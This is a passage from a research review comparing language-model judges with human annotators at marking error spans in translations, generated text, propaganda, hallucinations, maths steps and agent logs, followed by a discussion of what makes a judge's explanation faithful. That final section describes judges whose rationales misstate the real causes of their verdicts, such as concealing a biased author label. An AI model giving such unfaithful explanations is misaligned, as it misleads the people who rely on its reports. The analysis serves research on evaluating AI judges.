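| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 27.1 | 24.6 | 27.9 | 35.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 24.9 | 34.0 |

For English to German, both human annotators beat every model, and in 2022 they did so by at least ten points. For English to Chinese and Chinese to English, the best model did about as well as the annotators. In English to Chinese, this is partly because the annotators agreed so little with the gold annotation. The Chinese to English result is more impressive, since the annotators agreed with the gold annotation about as much as they did for German.

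On that last dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often than either person when it marked something, with a precision of 48.8%, but it missed more of the errors, with a recall of 33.9% compared with just under 40% for each person.

Models look better when they are judged only on the scores they give translations. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli found in 2025, on the same annotations, that automatic evaluators consistently matched or surpassed people at scoring translations. Perrella and colleagues think this is partly because a false alarm and a missed error can cancel out in an MQM score but not in a comparison of spans.

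### Which errors models miss

Almaghout and colleagues made the broadest comparison. Besides WMT data, they used translated web pages in 70 language pairs, with two rounds of human MQM annotation. The segments are long, at around 140 words for an English source text. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. The table shows the F-score between human annotators and the range of the four models' F-scores against the human annotations. In the rows for major and minor errors, errors match only if they have the same severity. In the rows for mistranslation and punctuation, they match only if they have the same category.

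| What is compared | WMT 2023, humans | WMT 2023, models | 70 pairs, humans | 70 pairs, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 | 0.36 | 0.23–0.33 |
| Shared characters | 0.43 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.25 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 | 0.20 | 0.10–0.24 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.27 | 0.15–0.19 |
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 | 0.29 | 0.12–0.30 |
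| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.02–0.06 | 0.18 | 0.02–0.05 |
| Error-free segments | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 | 0.18 | 0.00–0.15 |

The best models are close to people on major errors and mistranslations, and on the 70 language pairs Gemini was slightly ahead on both. They are much weaker on minor errors and hardly ever agree with people about punctuation. Almaghout and colleagues expect the weakness on minor errors to matter more as translation systems improve, because minor errors increasingly decide which of two good systems ranks higher.

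Neither people nor models agree on which segments are error-free. A segment of several paragraphs no longer counts as error-free once an annotator marks a single minor error, such as a misplaced comma, so disagreement about minor errors has a large effect here. On the WMT 2025 data, where ESA annotators mark much less, people reached 0.47 and the models 0.05 to 0.37. DeepSeek scored close to zero on all three datasets, presumably because it marked something in almost every segment.

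For scores, the comparison depends on the annotation protocol. On the 70 language pairs scored with the MQM formula, Gemini's alpha with the annotators was significantly higher than the annotators' alpha with one another in 25 pairs and significantly lower in seven. Twenty of those 25 pairs don't involve English, and people agreed least on such pairs. On the ESA scores from WMT 2025, Gemini did significantly better than the annotators in eight of the 44 combinations of language pair and text type and worse in 20, and the other three models did worse than Gemini. Almaghout and colleagues think people agree better under ESA because they set the score directly, while the MQM formula turns every difference in the number of marks into a difference in score.

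Absolute agreement was low almost everywhere. Across the 70 language pairs, people reached the usual agreement threshold of 0.667 on only a few, such as Russian to English and Chinese to English.

### English to Russian

Popov and colleagues report the strongest results for models. They took 300 English texts with two Russian translations each, favouring texts whose translations differed. Three professional linguists independently annotated every translation under RATE. The study treated two of the three annotations as gold standards and compared the third linguist's annotations and those of the models with both.

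In the table, any overlap counts as a match. The assessors are native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. The last column shows how often MQM scores calculated from the marks rank the two translations of a text in the same order as the gold annotation.

| Annotator | Span F-score | Major errors found (%) | Same order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT annotators | 20.6 | 26.6 | 42.7 |
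| Assessors, one translation at a time | 37.7 | 49.8 | 65.0 |
| Assessors, side by side | 42.8 | 55.7 | 68.0 |
| Third expert | 45.5 | 65.3 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one call | 47.9 | 67.8 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.4, one call | 48.7 | 74.7 | 67.0 |
| Three models, merged | 52.1 | 82.0 | 69.3 |

A single call to GPT-5.4 matched the gold annotations slightly more closely than another expert did. The merged list from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro included 82% of the major errors, while the expert found 65%.

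Saying that a model beats a human annotator means little unless we know which annotator. The experts typically spent 14 minutes on a segment and the assessors five, while WMT's annotators averaged about 68 seconds on English to Russian in 2025. Even xCOMET, with an F-score of 24.3, did better than the WMT annotators. In the earlier RATE study by Popov and colleagues, xCOMET and GPT-4o also did better, covering 33% to 44% of the errors that professional translators marked, compared with 21% for the WMT annotators.

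The models' lead over the expert disappears under MPP. Gemini's F-score falls to 39.6 and Claude's from 47.3 to 36.8. The drops in precision and recall that Popov and colleagues report imply F-scores of about 40 for the expert and 35 for GPT-5.4, which makes GPT-5.4 the worst of the three models under MPP, though it was the best under any-overlap matching. The models find the errors but mark too much text around them, which any-overlap matching doesn't penalise. When GPT-5.4 matched the marks that described the same error, the merged list scored 56.4 and the expert 53.1.

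This supports the claim that models find errors as well as experts do, but not that they mark the exact location as well. A translator can probably still fix an error if the highlight includes a few extra words, but a program that automatically replaces the marked text needs more accurate boundaries.

The expert and GPT-5.4 both have trouble judging how severe an error is. The expert finds 65% of major errors, but only 54% if marks rated as clearly minor (RATE levels 1 and 2) don't count. For GPT-5.4, the share drops from 75% to 61%.

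The expert beat the merged list by 6 percentage points at ordering translations by MQM score, or about 18 of the 300 pairs. Gemini alone was nearly level with the expert. Finding more errors therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better ranking. The merged list did better than the expert when accuracy and fluency were scored directly, at 67.7% and 73.7% compared with 67.3% and 70.0%. Showing both translations in one call raised Gemini 3 Flash from 68.0% to 73.3% on the MQM ranking but did not improve the F-score of any of the three models tested.

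A judge may also favour one kind of translation. When Kim and colleagues ranked the WMT 2026 systems with FACET, machine translations corrected by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may be more polished, or FACET may penalise translations that depart from the structure of the source.

### Why the results differ

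Almaghout and colleagues conclude that models are not yet a reliable substitute for human annotators, while Popov and colleagues call their best model judges expert-level. Both groups, like Perrella and colleagues, used some of the same WMT 2023 annotations, so it is possible to identify the source of part of the disagreement. The table shows F-scores averaged across English to German and Chinese to English.

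| Study | Matching | Humans | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perrella and colleagues | MPP | 39.2 | 36.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Almaghout and colleagues | Any overlap | 51 | 44 (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Popov and colleagues | Any overlap, one-to-one | 39.3 | 44.6 (GPT-5.4) |

The model scores in the last two rows are almost the same, but the human scores are 12 points apart. Popov and colleagues used a sample of 450 translations per language pair and let each mark match only one error. Almaghout and colleagues used nearly all the data and do not mention this restriction. Both humans and models score higher without it. If the matching rule explains the gap between the human scores, GPT-OSS-120B would score well below 44 under the stricter rule, and GPT-5.4 would be the better judge.

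The prompt also matters. Almaghout and colleagues gave their models an adapted version of the instructions for human annotators, without examples. Popov and colleagues tried a similar prompt on the WMT 2023 data and got an average score of 37.8, slightly below the second human's score. Using their own short instructions with two carefully chosen examples raised the average to 44.6. On the English to Russian data, the same change raised GPT-5.4's score from 32.8 to 48.7.

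Even with the better prompt, only GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the three models in the merged list reach the expert's score of 45.5 on English to Russian. Gemini 3 Flash scored 43.4 and Qwen-235B 39.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 24.6 because it marked about 12 errors per translation, while the expert marked five. The Apple study used earlier or related versions of these weaker models, plus GPT-OSS-120B.

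Reasoning settings probably explain less. Almaghout and colleagues switched reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, set it to low for GPT-OSS, and forced all answers into a fixed format, so the first two could not reason before listing errors. In the MPP comparison, Qwen3 also ran without built-in reasoning, but Perrella and colleagues prompted it to write out its analysis first, and it did nearly as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, scored 48.5 on English to Russian, almost the same as GPT-5.4. None of the three studies varied reasoning on its own, so its effect remains uncertain.

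The result also depends on the gold annotation. RATE experts mark so many errors that a judge's additional marks have a good chance of matching one. On the much sparser ESA data, GPT-5.4 with the same prompt scored slightly higher than the second annotator for Czech to German (28.3 to 27.2) and English to Chinese (18.3 to 16.7), but lower for English to Italian (19.4 to 22.6). The expert-level result may therefore not carry over to other languages and protocols.

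Models may have seen the WMT 2023 annotations in training, which could inflate their scores in all three studies. This problem doesn't affect Apple's comparison across 70 language pairs, because Apple never released that data. The best model in that comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an any-overlap F-score of 0.33, close to the 0.36 between human annotators.

### Translated test questions

Thellmann and colleagues tested judges on DeepL translations of English questions from popular tests of language models, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Professional translators annotated 25 items in each of nine languages, including German, Estonian and Lithuanian.

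With the 80% threshold for overlap, GPT-5.2 had an F-score of 0.55, compared with 0.15 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for LLaMA-4. GPT-5.2's recall was 0.44, so its precision must have been around 0.7. Most of what it marked matched the translators' annotations, but it missed more than half of the errors they had marked. Its scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages, but each language had only 25 items, so some of that spread could be chance. Only one translator annotated each language, so there is no human F-score to compare with 0.55.

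Errors in the English original caused some of the disagreement. One question has "terrestrial plants" where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German translation reproduces the mistake. A judge that marks the German word has found a real error but attributed it to the translation instead of the source. About 14% of Mistral Large's marks fell on source errors like this, compared with 8% of the translators' and 6% of GPT-5.2's. The comparison may favour GPT-5.2, because it had also identified the source errors.

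Some translation errors make a question impossible to answer correctly. In a French item from MMLU, "wrong" became "faux", which turned a question about morals into one about facts. A model that had answered the English version correctly failed the French one. Thellmann and colleagues found that translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. The estimate was similar whichever judge had marked the errors, even though some of the judges agreed poorly with the translators. Rough marks seem to be enough to estimate the average drop in accuracy, but correcting individual questions requires marks in the right places.

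## Marking errors outside translation

Annotators who mark errors in a translation can check it against the source text. In other tasks they may have only a table of data or their own judgement to rely on, and an error may span a whole step in an argument rather than a few words. By early 2025, models marking errors in text generated from data agreed with crowdworkers about as well as crowdworkers agreed with one another. Models did worse than experts at recognising propaganda, and their results on the logs of AI agents vary widely with the method.

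### Text from data, translations and propaganda

*LLMs as Span Annotators* compares six models with people on three tasks. In the first, annotators check weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models wrote from structured data, and mark errors such as statements that contradict the data or mislead the reader. The second uses ESA annotations of translations from WMT 2024. In the third, annotators look for 18 propaganda techniques, such as name-calling and appeals to fear, in news articles of about 900 words.

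Professional translators had annotated the translations, and experts had annotated the propaganda. For the generated text, the researchers tested 230 crowdworkers and invited the 50 whose marks agreed best with their own. The table gives the best score among the six models in each column. The F-scores give partial credit for partial overlap, and gamma is the chance-corrected coefficient for spans.

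| Task | Categories | F-score, same category | F-score, any category | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text from data | 6 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 2 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Propaganda | 18 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Marking propaganda looks much harder than marking translation errors only when the categories have to match. Models often marked the same passage as an expert but named a different technique. The experts also disagreed with each other, but their gamma of 0.31 before they resolved their disagreements was still well above the best model's 0.20.

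On text generated from data, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking mostly matched the level of agreement between two crowdworkers. This is a modest standard, because when seven of the researchers annotated the same 12 texts, their average F-score with one another was 0.44, higher than any model's score against the crowdworkers.

The researchers also checked a sample of marks by hand. On text generated from data, they judged 48% of the models' marks fully correct and 24% plainly wrong, compared with 45% and 29% for the crowdworkers. Most of the rest were partly correct or in the wrong category. The models' sample contained equal numbers of marks from each category, so rare kinds of error affect the models' rates more than they would in ordinary use. The models also differed widely, from 5 correct marks out of 18 for GPT-4o to 12 out of 18 for Gemini.

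Across the generated text and the propaganda, the models' correct marks overlapped with human marks by only 51%, or 24% if the category also had to match. As with the sparse ESA annotations, a low F-score here is partly due to errors that the annotators missed or classified differently.

Each mark came with a short reason, and about half of the reasons were correct. In one case, a model marked a statement about the length of a football match as an error and explained that the statement agreed with the data. The output format put the reason before the marked text, so the model apparently wrote that nothing was wrong and then marked the statement anyway. Asking for reasons made little difference to agreement, but asking Llama 3.3 for a chain of thought reduced its F-score from 0.20 to 0.09, because it often produced an argument against marking a real error.

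Crowdworkers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and took 129 seconds per text, compared with $3.60 and 22 seconds for o3-mini. All six models are now old, and later results on translation suggest that current models would agree with people better.

### Unsupported statements

A hallucination is a statement in a model's output that its sources or the facts don't support. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, included a task in 2025 on finding the hallucinated spans in models' answers. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) says the task covered 14 languages and notes that exact span boundaries are hard to pinpoint. *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi, 2025) describes a system in which one model proposed spans and three others voted on them. The system ranked first in Arabic and Basque.

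The competition data keep each annotator's marks separately, so they show how much annotators disagree about where an error starts and ends. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers measure hallucination detection, compares pairs of annotators on the English test set, which has 154 answers with about 11 sets of marks each. It looks at pairs in which both annotators marked something but not exactly the same characters. In 22% of these pairs, the two annotators marked the same number of separate passages and one person's marks lay inside the other's.

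Suppose an answer says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the year is wrong. One annotator marks "in 1932" and another marks only "1932". Belikova and Rykov argue that if the gold annotation shows an acceptable region instead of a unique boundary, a detector shouldn't lose points for marking a more specific part of it. Their measure, Span Coverage F1, combines two shares:

$$P_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{predicted spans that lie inside a gold span}}{\text{all predicted spans}}$$

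$$R_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{gold spans that contain a predicted span}}{\text{all gold spans}}$$

Span Coverage F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Unlike the usual span F-score, it changes when the gold and marked spans are swapped. If the gold span is "in 1932" and the detector marks "1932", the score is 1. If the spans are swapped, the score is 0, because the mark extends beyond the gold span. MPP gives 0.73 in both cases.

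Belikova and Rykov tested how the measures behave by scoring each annotator against two references built from the other annotators' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union contains every character that any of them marked. Belikova and Rykov also scored a prediction that marked only a single character inside each gold span.

| Measure | Against the majority | Against the union | One character per span |
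|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Character F-score | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The last column shows the measure's main weakness. A detector can get a perfect score by marking 3% of the hallucinated text, as long as its marks overlap every gold span. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting a character-based score alongside this measure.

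Their experiment compares only people, but it gives a rough standard for the competition. On English, an annotator's marks had an average intersection over union (the characters both marked, divided by those either marked) of 0.56 with the majority of the others. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.53 for its system, averaged over several languages. Because the languages differ, this shows only that a good system was already in the human range.

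### The first wrong step in an argument

Marking errors in mathematical reasoning avoids the problem of span boundaries because the unit is a whole step. ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, has been the usual test. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which the paragraphs of a solution are numbered and the model must return the number of the earliest one with an error, or −1 if there is none.

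The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). A model that locates the error in 60% of flawed solutions and accepts 90% of correct ones scores 0.72. A model that accepts every solution scores 0, so this score doesn't reward a judge for marking nothing, whereas macro-averaging does with translations.

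ProcessBench covers only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If step 3 contains a mistake and step 4 calculates correctly with the result, it is unclear whether step 4 is wrong. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for logic and science, is limited to the first error for the same reason. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, labels every step, so it needs a rule for such cases. If one step falsely reports a dog barking, a later step that only repeats this counts as correct, but a step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as wrong.

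Even which step counts as the first error depends on a convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier to flag the first step that lacks a justification, even if the step is true. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. During training, the number of solutions in which the verifier flagged an earlier step than ProcessBench did rose from 158 to 379. The difference in conventions would explain this increase, but *LeanPRM* presents that explanation as an untested guess.

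The 2026 results mostly concern verifiers trained for this task. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the best verifier overall was trained on many step-by-step annotations, and one trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) calls the task difficult even for strong verifiers, but cites benchmark papers from 2024 and 2025. None of this is good evidence about the strongest current models, which can prove major theorems and may find such errors much more easily.

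### Faults in the logs of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, for instance by searching the web or running code, and a log records each step. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 such logs with 841 annotated errors. The tasks were research questions from GAIA and software repairs from SWE-bench. Each error belongs to one entry in the log, such as a call to a model or tool.

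Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement between annotators, but their figure comes from a review in which a second person changed about 5% of the entries. The reviewers saw the original labels, so this isn't independent agreement. Only 29% of entries contain an error, so these changes could affect almost a fifth of the entries with errors.

*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on these logs. Some models read the whole log at once. In the paper's own system, GPT-5.4 checked each entry separately and also assessed the agent's overall behaviour. The table shows the share of reported errors that were in an entry with an annotated error.

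| Method | GAIA | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole log (2025 result) | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole log | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole log | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4, whole log | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4, entry by entry | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gain from checking entries separately is very large, which makes sense for logs that can exceed a model's input limit. Its exact size is less certain, because Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and this measure doesn't count missed errors. Three newer models also did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in 2025, which is odd and may mean that the two studies ran the test differently.

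The gold labels are inconsistent too. In one log, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's entry in steps 4 and 5, but to the model's entry in steps 6 and 7. A judge that consistently chose either the tool's entry or the model's would be marked wrong on half of these steps.

Other benchmarks label the step where a failure began. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), computer science students annotated 1,140 failed logs averaging 156 steps each. In one log, an agent planning a trip treated a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a different budget mistake but not this one. The students had to find the step where the pricing error first appeared, although it affected many later steps.

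Two students chose exactly the same step in 40% of cases. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Zhang and colleagues' method found the reference step in 24% of logs, compared with 8% when the model was given the whole log at once. The human and model figures aren't strictly comparable, because experts had resolved disagreements in the reference labels, but the model probably still did worse than the students.

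Some results are much higher, though they may not carry over to new systems. The trained locator in *RecordRoute* (2026) found the exact step in 82% of logs from tasks it had not seen in training. On logs from unfamiliar agent software, it found the exact step in 49%, no better than always choosing the last step. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) came within five steps of the critical error in 73% of logs, but chose the critical step or one of the three before it in only 50%. This second, stricter test is meant for systems that intervene before an error causes damage.

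The selection of logs can also make the task easier. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, started with 1,890 research logs that contained errors and kept 1,000, partly because the errors had clear boundaries. Two models proposed candidate errors before the experts reviewed them, so the gold labels may also over-represent errors that models can detect.

### Passages offered as reasons for a court outcome

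*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, January 2026) is about locating reasons rather than errors. The researchers trained a small classifier, LEGAL-BERT, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They then used two automatic methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages that seemed to drive its predictions.

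For ten cases, one legal expert selected passages from the facts that supported a violation. A second expert reviewed 30 documents, made up of these selections and the extracts from ISR and MaRC, and judged whether the passages supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish one. ISR's extracts met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's met neither in seven. Many of the automatic extracts were fragments such as "stated that, based", while the first expert had chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous passages. The automatic extracts had done well on tests of whether the classifier relied on them, so a good result on those tests does not ensure that an extract is useful to a lawyer.

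Namazov and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B to assess the same 30 documents. Agreement with the second expert was highest for Llama on sufficiency, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71). Only two of the 18 intervals across models, prompts and criteria clearly exclude zero.

The sample is too small to show how well models can do this. The 30 documents come from only ten cases, and only one person assessed them, so it is unclear how far experts would agree. A model might also agree with the assessor to some extent by preferring readable paragraphs to broken fragments, without any legal judgement.

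### When the location can be checked

These tasks leave different things for annotators to dispute.

| Task | What annotators can check against | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Text from data | The data | How many words to mark, and which category |
| Unsupported statements | Sources and known facts | How many words to mark |
| Mathematical steps | The rules of mathematics | Whether a true but unjustified step counts |
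| Agent logs | The task and the outcome | Which of several linked steps was the origin |
| Propaganda | Only the definitions of the techniques | Whether a passage is propaganda, and of what kind |
| Court cases | The facts and the verdict | Which facts justify the verdict |

Mathematics comes closest to having error locations that can be checked, but even a mechanical check can go wrong. *LeanPRM* labels each step of a solution by translating it into Lean, a language in which a program can verify proofs. One step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but it is labelled an error because the translation refers to the theorem in a form that Lean's library doesn't accept.

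If people agree on the error and differ only over its edges, a more lenient measure solves most of the problem. Span Coverage F1, for example, is lenient towards marks that lie inside the gold span. Leniency helps much less with agent logs. In *LongRCA Bench*, counting two students as agreeing if they chose steps within five of each other raised agreement only from 40% to 50%, and 38% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. The students in those distant pairs had mostly blamed different events, so a model that agrees with one of them will disagree with the other.

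## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. An explanation can therefore give the same reasons as an expert and still be unfaithful, if it misrepresents what produced the judge's verdict. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition. The definition is only an intuition, because nobody has settled what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare it with a text.

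Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, say that a faithful explanation accurately describes causal information about the decision. For example, a rationale that attributes a low score to the use of the wrong language is faithful if using the wrong language did lower the score.

Faithfulness is easy to confuse with other good qualities of an explanation.

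| Property | Question | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Did the stated reasons produce the verdict? | Experiments on the judge |
| Plausibility | Do people find the explanation convincing? | Ask them |
| Correctness | Is the explanation right about the text? | Read the text and its source |
| Agreement | Do experts give the same reasons? | Compare with a gold annotation |
| Completeness | Does the explanation include everything that mattered? | Experiments on everything that could have mattered |
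| Self-consistency | Do the judge's verdicts and explanations fit together? | Change the input and compare the outputs |

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood a model well enough to judge whether its explanation is faithful just by reading it wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with gold annotations doesn't help either, because a faithful explanation of a mistaken verdict has to include the mistaken reasoning behind it.

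Even a useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted content words, but the highlights would never show what the model had relied on.

Self-consistency is harder to separate from faithfulness because most faithfulness tests involve changing the input and examining only the outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model might produce its answers and explanations through different internal processes whose outputs happen to be consistent. The paper compares these tests to a police interrogation,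 in which a suspect may keep a false story straight, and a test of the model's internal workings to a lie detector.

Formal definitions have problems of their own. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, say that a judge's explanation $e$ is faithful if it reflects exactly the features $X$ of the texts that determine the ranking $r$. They express this as

$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

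The formula requires that the explanation adds no information about the ranking once we know the relevant features of the texts. This doesn't capture the definition, because every explanation passes, including false ones, if the features fully determine the ranking. And if the ranking varies between runs, any explanation that names the winner fails, however accurate it is. Tapwal and colleagues consider the condition too hard to verify directly, and instead measure whether irrelevant cues change the judge's rankings and explanations.

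### An author label and a real error

Suppose a translation is labelled as a student's work. A judge gives it 60 out of 100 and, in its rationale, cites a mistranslated word that experts also mark. The table shows how two judges that both give this score and rationale might score altered versions.

| Input | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Label and error | 60 | 60 |
| Error corrected | 60 | 80 |
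| Label removed | 80 | 80 |
| Error corrected and label removed | 80 | 100 |

Judge A's rationale is correct and agrees with the experts, but it is unfaithful because the error made no difference to the score. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar case with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A model classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran", but highlights "disappointed" as its explanation. They suggest that training a model to imitate human explanations encourages this, since people avoid giving reasons that look prejudiced.

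Judge B is harder to classify. Its rationale is true, because the error did lower the score by 20 points, but it omits the label, which lowered the score by another 20. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an omission like this may show only that the explanation is incomplete. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, would call the rationale unfaithful, because they require an explanation to disclose all the relevant causes.

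Specifying what the rationale is supposed to explain resolves part of this dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg note that people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank something, but not why he chose water over tea. Judge B's rationale explains why the translation scored lower than a corrected version with the same label. A developer looking for bias wants to know why it scored lower than an identical translation without the label, which the rationale doesn't explain.

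### A spelling that experts accept

A judge takes 10 points off a translation for the spelling "colour", and its rationale gives the spelling as the reason. The rationale is faithful, because changing the word to "color" restores the 10 points. But it is incorrect to call the spelling an error, and the rationale disagrees with the experts, who don't mark the word because the client accepts both spellings.

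Philosophers draw a similar distinction for human actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which justify an action, from motivating reasons, which guide the person who acts. An expert's annotation lists normative reasons for a low score. A faithful explanation gives the counterpart of motivating reasons. It only has to identify the causes of the model's output correctly, so the model need not have motives.

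Barez and colleagues would not call this rationale faithful, because their definition also requires sound reasoning. That requirement makes sense for deciding whether to trust a model, but it groups the spelling rationale with Judge A's, although the two call for different responses. The spelling rationale shows what went wrong, so a developer can fix the problem by adding a line to the prompt, whereas Judge A's rationale points to the wrong cause.

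Disagreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, because the judge may have accurately explained a strange verdict.

### A score added up from marked spans

When a program computes an MQM score from a judge's error spans, the spans fully account for the total. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems built on the same principle, in which one component selects some words from a text and another makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers often call such explanations faithful by construction, since the other words can't affect the second component.

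They can still affect the first component. The selecting component may have made the decision and then picked words that lead the second component to the same result. It can even pass on the decision through the pattern of its selection, for example by choosing words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg checked whether this was possible in three existing systems that sort news articles by topic. A classifier that saw only the positions of the selected words was right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The positions therefore carried some information about the answer, but this doesn't prove that the systems used it.

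A judge that marks errors has similar freedom, as in the earlier example where a note about a phone app changed an error's rating from minor to major. The marked spans faithfully explain how the score was added up, but whether they faithfully explain the judge's assessment of the text depends on why it marked them.

### Two causes out of three

Suppose a judge deducts 20 points from 100 for a mistranslation, 10 for a wrong name and 10 for an awkward sentence, giving a score of 60. Its rationale mentions only the mistranslation and the wrong name. A claim that these errors lowered the score would be faithful but incomplete, while a claim that they were the only problems the judge counted would be false.

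*Why Not?* (2026), a paper about explaining the decisions of planning software, separates three requirements that help define faithfulness. An explanation is sound if everything it cites is a real constraint with the role claimed for it. It is complete if the cited constraints are together enough to produce the result, and minimal if no smaller set of them would be enough.

By these standards, the same two errors can be a complete explanation of one result but not of another. If the pass mark is 75, they fully explain why the text failed, because they bring the score down to 70 by themselves. They are also a minimal explanation, since neither error alone would bring it below 75. But they don't fully explain the score of 60.

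Zaman and Srivastava distinguish two kinds of omission. The model may have reached its answer by several routes and the explanation gives only one of them, or it may have followed a single route and the explanation leaves out part of it. In the second case, the reported reasons might not be enough to produce the verdict. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their measure can't tell these cases apart.

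### Two causes that each suffice

Suppose a judge gives at most 50 to any translation with a major error. A translation contains a wrong date and a wrong name, both major, and gets 50. The rationale cites the date. Correcting either error alone leaves the score at 50 because the other remains. Correcting both raises it to 90.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks shatter it together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. If something is a cause only when removing it alone would change the outcome, then neither rock caused the bottle to break, which can't be right.

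This can happen with real evaluators. Five major errors are enough to bring xCOMET's span score to its minimum of 0, so if a translation has six, correcting any one of them leaves it at 0.

The case is different if the judge stops reading at the first major error. The wrong date then produces the score of 50, and the wrong name would do so only if the date were right. Citing the date is faithful even though correcting it would leave the score at 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives a similar example, in which one assassin holds fire on seeing another pull the trigger. David Lewis, who developed the best-known counterfactual theory, identified the real cause by following the chain of events from the shot to the death, and no such chain leads from the assassin who didn't fire. For a judge, this would mean examining the steps between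 the text and the score, because the score can be the same whether or not the judge stops early.

Lewis thought people had no clear judgement about what to say when neither cause takes effect first. One solution is to change the explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a beetle whose wings grow unusually long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than either mutation, since the wings would not have grown so long without it. Similarly, "the translation contains at least one major error" explains the score of 50 better than the date does. It also passes the test, because correcting all the major errors raises the score.

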